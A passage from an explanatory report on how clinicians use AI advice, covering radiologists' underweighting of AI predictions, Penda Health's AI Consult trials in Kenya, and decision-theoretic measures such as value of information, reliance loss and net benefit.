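| How she uses the AI's prediction | Her odds are multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratio, full weight | 0.67 | 40% |
| Correct ratio, weight of 0.26 | 0.90 | 47% |
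| Treated as independent, full weight | 2.00 | 67% |
| Treated as independent, weight of 0.26 | 1.20 | 54% |

Underweighting alone moves her to 47%, which is too small a change but in the right direction, so she would still be better off with the AI than without it. Double counting moves her in the wrong direction, and underweighting then limits the error. Training her to trust the AI more would push her from 54% towards 67%.

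### The mistakes in the data

The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI. The best-fitting version of the model included both mistakes, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own reading. Only this version reproduced the radiologists' average response to AI predictions between 20% and 60%, which was to raise their probabilities when a correct update would have lowered them.

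The next table groups the radiologists' assessments by what happens if someone treats the AI's prediction as independent. It shows how much seeing the prediction changed the radiologists' error and how much it would have changed the error of an ideal decision-maker, who combines all the evidence correctly.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in radiologists' error | Change in ideal error |
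|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, evidence not overstated | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Right direction, evidence overstated | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The ideal decision-maker is a high standard for comparison. The researchers trained a statistical model on the experiment's data to work out what each AI prediction meant for each kind of case, which a radiologist who has seen fifty examples can hardly know. The estimates also assume that radiologists' stated probabilities capture everything that they and the AI both took from the image. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

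A newer experiment casts doubt on the form of the formula. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 US residents judge from photographs whether people were over 21. An AI then told them only whether "over 21" or "under 21" was more likely. Participants barely changed their beliefs when the AI confirmed a strong belief, and changed them most when it contradicted one. The log-odds formula predicts small changes in strong beliefs, and it captured only 42% of the predictable variation in people's answers.

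A simpler rule captured 91%. Under this rule, people keep a belief that already fits the advice, and otherwise move 56% of the way to 50%. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a person was over 21 would move to about 32% after the AI disagreed. Telling half of the participants the AI's accuracy did not change the pattern, so publishing an accuracy figure may do little to correct how people use advice.

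The radiologists saw a probability from CheXpert instead of a verdict, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Kovach and colleagues fitted the log-odds formula to their own participants' data and found that they underweighted the AI too. They also re-analysed the radiologists' data and saw signs that confident predictions had the largest effect when they contradicted a strong belief. The weight of 0.26 is therefore better read as an average across cases than as a constant.

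### The AI or the radiologist, but rarely both

If radiologists combine evidence badly, a hospital could avoid asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a policy that uses the AI's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. Each case goes to the option with the lowest total cost, counting the expected harm from mistakes and $10 for a radiologist's time. The researchers set the cost of a false alarm at half that of a missed finding, based on the radiologists' own decisions, and tried a wide range of dollar values for a missed finding.

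For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. When the cost is very high, radiologists handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction.

When the AI's prediction is close to zero, radiologists do better with it, but the AI alone does better still and takes none of their time. When the prediction is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do best without seeing its prediction. Showing them the prediction is therefore the best choice in only a few cases. If radiologists were ideal decision-makers, the best policy would have the AI decide only 21% of cases alone, even if a missed finding cost $10,000, and radiologists would decide the rest with the AI.

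The policy also applies to only one finding at a time. If the AI rules out an opacity but a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib, the hospital saves little time. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read cases the same way under the new system, but a radiologist who receives a case without a prediction could infer that the AI was unsure and read it differently. Legal liability is left out, and the researchers caution that the result may not hold for generative AI.

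*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians working alone, with an AI, and with an AI that withheld predictions it was likely to get wrong. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI, and 62% with the selective version. Withholding predictions prevented most of the harm from bad advice, but it also increased false negatives, which are often more dangerous than false positives.

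The advice to hide uncertain predictions may not apply to other tasks. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and showed people its prediction for the rest, which they decided themselves. But showing the prediction helped negligibly beyond automating the confident cases. People again gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they distrusted the AI.

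A hospital's costs also change, for example when its specialists are busy. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can recalculate such a policy for new costs without retraining the underlying model. The method also treats how to display the AI's output as part of the decision. In three tests, including one with the radiologists' data, its policies did at least as well as the alternatives.

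CheXpert dates from 2019, and a stronger AI could change which option is best. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically what happens to people who double count:

- If they share little evidence with the AI, even a weak AI helps them.
- If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes them worse and a strong one makes them better.
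- If they share most of it, showing them the AI's output is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

In all three situations, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This result comes from a model and is not a forecast for radiology, but it suggests a drawback to giving an AI the clinical history as well as the X-ray. The AI would probably become more accurate, but it would also use more of the same evidence as the radiologist, who would then count more evidence twice.

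### Who benefits

About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment improved with AI. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could show the AI's predictions only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to tell who would improve, using data from 140 of the radiologists on 15 findings. On a scale of 0 to 100, radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease.

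Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest radiology, nor having used AI tools before predicted which radiologists would benefit. Less accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more either.

That last result depends on measuring skill and improvement on separate cases, as Yu and colleagues did. A radiologist who has bad luck on a few cases without AI will look weak, and will probably do better next time with or without help. If researchers use the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, the AI therefore seems to help weak radiologists most. When Yu and colleagues deliberately did this, they found a strong but false relationship between the two.

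In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. This does not necessarily contradict the finding on experience by Yu and colleagues, who measured the net effect of all advice, right and wrong. An experienced radiologist who rejects more bad predictions may also reject more good ones, and so gain no more overall than an inexperienced one.

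The AI's accuracy mattered far more. When its probability was within 20 points of the expert panel's, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors grew by 16.8 points, though this happened in only 371 assessments. Predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. A hospital can't use this to choose which cases to use the AI on, because nobody knows at the time how wrong a prediction is, but it is a strong reason to want a more accurate AI.

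*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) re-analysed all 227 radiologists and found that accuracy and calibration weakly predicted who gained from the AI. Calibration here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their actual accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated ones gained more, as did the less accurate ones when calibration was equal. The calibration result makes sense, because radiologists have to know when their own judgement is unreliable to know when to defer to the AI.

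But the differences were small. Average accuracy across the 15 findings rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. A typical difference in calibration was associated with about half a percentage point of extra improvement, and this link was no longer statistically significant with a more detailed measure of calibration.

Research on other kinds of imaging provides some support for the overall result. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies on a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement with AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

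### Two years of practice in a hospital system

The radiologists in these experiments had little time to get used to the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year, this had fallen to 12%, though some radiologists still rejected half and others accepted nearly all.

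Underweighting may therefore fade with practice, although the AI or the mix of patients could also have changed over that time. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. But more agreement with the AI does not necessarily mean more accurate diagnoses. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right or stopped checking as carefully.

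## Decision support in Kenyan clinics: better records, same patient outcomes

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has built a language model into its electronic medical record. The tool, called AI Consult, checks each record while the clinician fills it in and raises an alert if it finds a problem, so clinicians don't have to ask for advice. In a randomized trial published in June 2026, independent physicians gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had AI Consult, but the trial found no clear benefit for their patients.

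### From a button to automatic alerts

Clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors, see most of Penda's patients. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to consult.

The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, had a button that sent the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o for feedback. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes they made with confidence, a weakness of any chat tool that doctors must open themselves.

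Even clinicians who clicked the button often changed nothing. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024 and found that clinicians had made no changes in 62% of them. By the physicians' count, clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. This contrast is less alarming than it sounds, because a clinician can "follow" some harmful advice by doing nothing. In most of the cases that reviewers considered serious, the model had failed to correct something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes.

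Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025. Whenever a clinician leaves one of five parts of the record (main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

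Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Earlier alerts avoid this problem, but they can respond only to what the clinician has typed. If Maria's clinician never asked about her flight, the model could prompt the clinician to take a fuller history, but its advice could not take the flight into account.

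### Fewer errors in the 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. The research team came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

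To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits where clinicians didn't have the tool. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that such high error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the improvement.

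The reviewers also often disagreed. Two reviewers rating the same treatment gave scores within one point of each other only 67% of the time. This makes the true error rate uncertain but doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Reviewers who don't know which group a record comes from will make random mistakes in both, which usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one.

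The improvement was larger after Penda began coaching its staff in March. In the first month, clinicians received training but no follow-up, and they left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the control group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked.

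| | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors (95% interval) | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Reduction in treatment errors (95% interval) | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |
| Visits with a red alert left unresolved | 35–40% | Fell to 20% |

Coaching probably helped, but during the first month Penda had also fixed a delay in the alerts and adjusted what triggered them. The intervals for the two periods overlap, so chance may also explain part of the difference.

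Coaching also rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, which they could do in some cases by changing the treatment and in others by writing more. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult typically wrote notes of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% when physicians graded the records and 21.5% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may grade notes more favourably when clinicians wrote them with feedback from another language model.

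Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached about 40% of them. Among those reached, 3.8% of patients seen with AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients seen without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A randomized trial with 9,347 patients

Three of the same researchers worked on a later trial designed to measure patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomized clinicians rather than patients because clinicians could apply what they learned from alerts to patients in the control group. The trial ran in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025 and still used GPT-4o.

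The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a hospital or other higher-level facility, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event.

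Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) seen with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) seen without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Both differences could be due to chance.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

Randomly assigning 103 clinicians did not spread the two groups' patients evenly across the 16 clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and only 90 in the AI Consult group, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse.

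In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a fifth in both clinics:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The combined failure rate is still higher with the tool because three quarters of the patients seen with it were at the clinic where failures are more common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within each clinic.

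Clinicians also differ in how often their patients' treatment fails. If one officer with AI Consult saw 300 patients and treatment failed for 15 of them, that officer alone would account for about 15% of the group's failures, whether or not the tool contributed to them. The trial's statistical model allows each officer to have a different underlying failure rate, so one unusual officer affects the result less.

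The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, but still uncertain. Michigan Public describes it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. However, the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these 14 results are not independent confirmations.

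### Better ratings but similar prescriptions

The panel also reviewed 2,000 records for quality. With AI Consult, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (interval 1.28 to 2.36) and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). If 70% of diagnoses had been appropriate without the tool, about 80% would be appropriate with it. But reviewers answered on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so part of the improvement may come from higher ratings for plans that would have been acceptable anyway.

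The researchers also checked particular decisions, which depend less on a reviewer's general impression. None of those in the table clearly improved.

| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision on antibiotics for fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
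| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) | 0.68 (0.37–1.23) |
| Child referred to a nutritionist | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) | 1.14 (0.61–2.13) |

More than three quarters of patients with a fever received antibiotics in both groups. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the prescribing habit may be too ingrained for an alert to change. This comparison was small, so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. The comparison of new blood pressure diagnoses is more informative because it covers more than 5,500 adults, and its interval includes at most a small increase.

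Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, perhaps because clinicians chose cheaper drugs. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system. The researchers did this analysis after the trial.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult raised a red alert. It rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified.

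| Clinician's response | Cases | Judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Fully followed the advice | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Partly followed it | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Most of the unjustified responses (487 of 716) came from clinicians who had taken some of the advice. These figures don't show how much the rest of the advice mattered. Changing a dangerous prescription but not adding a follow-up date could count as an unjustified response, and so could ignoring the alert completely.

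The reviewers had to read the model's advice to judge the response, and the advice may have anchored their judgment. They also worked from records, which may not show that a patient refused a test or that the clinician gave the advice aloud. Some alerts overlooked practical details. In the earlier study, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything up.

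Even so, the panel thought that only 18 of the 232 clinicians who did not follow the advice had a good reason. As in the GPT-5.4 trial, clinicians left much good advice out of the treatment plan. Automatic alerts reach clinicians who never ask for help, but a clinician can acknowledge an alert without reading it properly or acting on it.

### Better notes are not always better care

A record can improve without any change in the patient's care. If an alert prompts a clinician to write down a normal breathing rate they had already checked, the diagnosis becomes easier to defend and a reviewer may rate it more highly, but the patient still goes home with the same medicine.

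In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter. Community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, interviewed patients and wrote care plans, then revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. For 59 of the patients, academic doctors who had only the records also rated both plans.

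The academic doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the share was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same patients found errors in 93% of the original plans, and their figure was only four points lower for the revised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across 450 patients, the physicians' figure fell by one point. The health workers said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care.

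Laboratory tests gave an independent check. After receiving the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one test of each kind was positive. They ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

The academic doctors may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose revised plans included more treatment for it. The academic doctors had more training and may have better understood the long-term risk, but the treating physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the medicine. The 59 patients were also unusual, chosen because the treating physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or the revised one as much better or worse.

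Despite the Nigerian result, the better ratings in Kenya may reflect more than better writing. The patients, staff and software were different, and the Kenyan clinicians actually treated people according to their plans. But the Kenyan panel also worked from records, so its ratings may overstate how much care improved.

### How much the null result can rule out

The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is "probably modest". That is true of the number of patients helped, because only about 20 in every 1,000 had a treatment failure. In relative terms, the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the trial doesn't rule out a large proportional benefit or a small harm.

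Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the control group. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these events, and the team decided not to extend the study. Treatment failure is more common, but confirming that it fell by about a quarter would still take 40,000 to 50,000 patients, according to a rough calculation based on the trial's assumptions.

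A real improvement in care could easily produce this result. In the 2025 rollout, clinicians with AI Consult made treatment errors in about seven fewer visits per 100. If one error in 50 leads to a treatment failure, preventing those errors would avoid about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, far too few for this trial to detect. Most errors may do no lasting harm because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

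Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's clinics had little room to improve because they already had regular audits, peer review and feedback. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 rollout, where reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Either the clinics had plenty of room to improve, or most of what the reviewers counted as errors made little difference to patients within two weeks.

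Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. A longer trial might find one, but clinicians with AI Consult were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. Any long-term benefit would therefore have to come mainly from other conditions or from better treatment of patients who were already diagnosed.

Patients also may not know when their treatment was wrong. In the 2025 rollout, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some of those given inappropriate medicines may have been satisfied simply because they left with a prescription. A tool that leads clinicians to withhold unnecessary antibiotics could therefore send more patients back to a clinic with the same cough, and the trial could count some of those visits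 as treatment failures.

The control group may also have benefited from AI Consult. Penda's earlier study ended four days before the trial began, and some control clinicians had probably used the tool before. During that study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult. This suggests that they were learning from it, although long use might also erode skills. One clinician noticed "a ripple effect on non users of AI". If control clinicians had already learned from the alerts, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

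Getting clinicians to act on good advice may matter more than replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, which might give better advice. The panel already considered nearly 92% of the advice on red alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed less than a fifth of it.

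## How to measure whether advice improved a decision

In Kenya, reviewers gave better ratings to clinicians who had AI Consult, but the trial found no clear change in treatment failure within 14 days. Decision theory provides a common scale for such results, on which even a very accurate model can do badly. Researchers score how bad each kind of mistake is, then calculate how much advice lowers the average score of people's choices, called the expected loss.

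### Two models for triage

Suppose 10% of the people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have an emergency. Staying at home with an emergency has a harm score of 20, going to hospital without one has a score of 1, and a correct choice has a score of 0. These numbers are invented, and only the ratio of the two harm scores matters. Here, missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless visit.

Without information to tell people apart, everyone must make the same choice. If everyone stays at home, the average loss is 2.00 per person (10% of 20). If everyone goes to hospital, it is 0.90 (90% of 1), so going is the better choice without advice.

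The table compares two models. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that a model flags, and specificity is the share of non-emergencies in which it correctly advises staying at home.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 98% |
| Specificity | 98.9% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Missed emergencies per 1,000 people | 40 | 2 |
| Needless visits per 1,000 people | 10 | 198 |
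| Average cost if everyone follows the advice | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Model B makes four times as many mistakes, but nearly all of them are cheap. Amin and colleagues define the value of information as the largest drop in expected loss that a signal makes possible:

value of information = expected loss of the best choice without the signal − expected loss of the best choice after each signal

Model A has a value of 0.09 per person (0.90 − 0.81), and Model B has a value of 0.66. A program that always replied "stay at home" would be 90% accurate but have a value of zero.

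A's small value depends on how much harm is assigned to a missed emergency. Of the people advised to stay at home, 4.3% have an emergency. With the harm set at 20, staying at home is the better choice only if the risk is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If the harm were set at 25, a sensible person would go to hospital regardless of A's advice, so A would have no value despite being 95% accurate.

The value of information is never negative for an ideal user, but real users can end up worse off. Suppose people heed a random 60% of model B's alarms and otherwise stay at home. Per 1,000 people, they miss 41 emergencies and make 119 needless visits, for an average loss of 0.94. That is worse than sending everyone to hospital without a model. They would have to heed more than 62% of the alarms to do better.

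### Following too little advice or the wrong advice

Because those users miss so many alarms, their cost is 0.70 higher than it would be if they followed B. This figure alone doesn't show a developer what to fix, because people may follow advice too rarely, or often enough but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems.

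They define reliance as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the real person with two ideal users who have the same information. The first can choose either answer in each case. The second must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but picks the best cases in which to do so. The difference in performance between the two ideal users is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The difference between the second ideal user and the real person is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

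In the triage example, people are inclined to stay at home, so they disagree with B whenever it raises an alarm. If they know nothing beyond the alarm, they should heed every one, because a third of the alarms are real. In that case they also can't tell real alarms from false ones, so it doesn't matter which 60% they heed, and the whole loss comes from heeding too few.

Now suppose people can also tell whether their symptoms are getting worse.

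| Alarms per 1,000 people | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms getting worse | 93 | 85 |
| Symptoms steady | 5 | 113 |

An ideal user heeds the 178 alarms in the first row, which make up 60% of all alarms. The user ignores the other 118, because ignoring them adds 100 (5 × 20) to the loss and heeding them would add 113. People who heed a random 60% of alarms therefore follow B as often as they should, and all of their loss is discrimination loss.

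Their behaviour and its cost are the same in both versions, but the first group needs to follow more alarms and the second needs to know which ones to follow. Even so, the second group would also benefit from following more alarms. If they followed every one, their cost would fall to 0.238, almost as low as the ideal user's 0.225, although they would technically be over-relying on B. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention against one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

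Guo and colleagues' approach also judges people by what they could have known when choosing, rather than by hindsight. Under the reliance rates used in the CORA study, giving up a right answer for wrong advice is a mistake even if the advice was very likely to be right.

A re-analysis of three earlier experiments changed what each seemed to show. In one, which used questions from a law school admission test, the original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

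In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal user would have gained little from adding human judgement. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of finding complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss (the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely) but a slightly higher discrimination loss (the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad). Asking doctors to answer first may likewise bring the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping them recognise bad advice.

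The method requires a record of each person's answer before they see the advice, which many trials don't collect. It also applies only when the person ends up with either their own original answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover cases such as a doctor adding two of a model's five suggestions to a treatment plan.

### What the model adds to what the person knows

A high benchmark score suggests that a model's answer is valuable on its own, but what matters to a user is its marginal value. Amin and colleagues define this as the value of the person's and the model's information together minus the value of the person's information alone. If a model only repeats what a doctor already knows, its marginal value is close to zero, however accurate it is. An answer with little value on its own can still have marginal value. For a rare disease, the doctor's evidence and the model's may each be too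 weak to justify treatment but strong enough together. The benefit people actually get is the marginal value minus a penalty for using the advice badly.

Two equally accurate models can therefore differ in how much they could help. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 421 people guessed the prices of 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. People saw six facts about each house, but two had meaningless labels such as "Feature X". One model used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were 14.3% and 14.5%, but the researchers estimated that the first could add roughly twice as much to people's own guesses.

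The first model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, only slightly more than the second model's 6.0. Its advantage came from participants who also saw highlights marking the facts that gave the model something to add. For them, the reductions were 6.9 points with the first model and 5.3 with the second. The published averages imply that without highlights, the reductions were about 5.9 and 6.3 points, so the first model helped slightly less. Its more useful information seems to have helped people only when the display pointed to it.

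Guo and colleagues also measured how much of the available information ended up in people's decisions. They used data from an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value, and people's own judgements about 15%. With the AI's help, people's judgements contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions. The belief weights in the radiology study describe how people combine evidence, and this measure shows how much useful information they lose when they do so.

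### Net benefit

Researchers who test medical prediction models often use a related measure called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It requires a threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

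Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease, and w is the odds at the threshold. In the triage example, the threshold is 1 in 21, so the odds are 1 to 20 and w is 0.05. Model B's net benefit is 0.98 × 0.10 − 0.22 × 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.088. This is as good as catching 88 emergencies per 1,000 people with no needless visits. The average cost in the example equals 2 minus 20 times the net benefit, so both measures give the same ranking of the options.

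People may disagree about how bad a missed emergency is. Decision curve analysis therefore plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one. The table shows this comparison at three thresholds.

| Net benefit per 1,000 people | Miss as bad as 4 needless visits | 20 needless visits | 100 needless visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold probability | 20% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
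| Everyone stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone goes to hospital | −125 | 55 | 91 |
| Everyone follows Model A | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone follows Model B | 49 | 88 | 96 |
| People heed 60% of B's alarms | 29 | 53 | 58 |

Model A is better if a missed emergency is only four times as bad as a needless visit, and model B is better in the other two columns. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) note in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* that the method doesn't need the outside data on costs and preferences that a full decision analysis typically requires. Someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable.

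Ordinary measures of a model's quality can leave a doctor unsure whether to use it. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict prostate cancer. One was better at ranking patients by risk, but its probabilities were somewhat inaccurate. A doctor can't tell from this which model would lead to better decisions about biopsies.

Net benefit is usually calculated as if everyone followed the model's advice. In a trial with users, researchers can instead calculate it from the sensitivity and specificity of people's final choices, as in the last row of the table. In the German trial of self-triage, people who saw ChatGPT's advice made worse choices in mild cases and possibly better ones in emergencies. Net benefit could show how much worse a missed emergency must be than a wrong choice in a mild case for the advice to do more good than harm.

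### Study choices that change the result

Information has value only if it can change what someone does. Suppose Maria has a swollen calf, and her doctor can't tell whether the cause is a clot or a burst cyst behind the knee. If the doctor would order the same ultrasound either way, a model that ranks the two correctly adds nothing at that point, but a study that scores diagnoses would still record an improvement. In the Oxford trial, the gap between the chatbots and their users was much wider for naming conditions than for choosing where to seek care, and in the first GPT-4 trial, most of the points were for reasoning. Measuring patient outcomes avoids this problem, but outcomes also depend on luck, and the Kenyan trial had too few treatment failures to detect a modest benefit.

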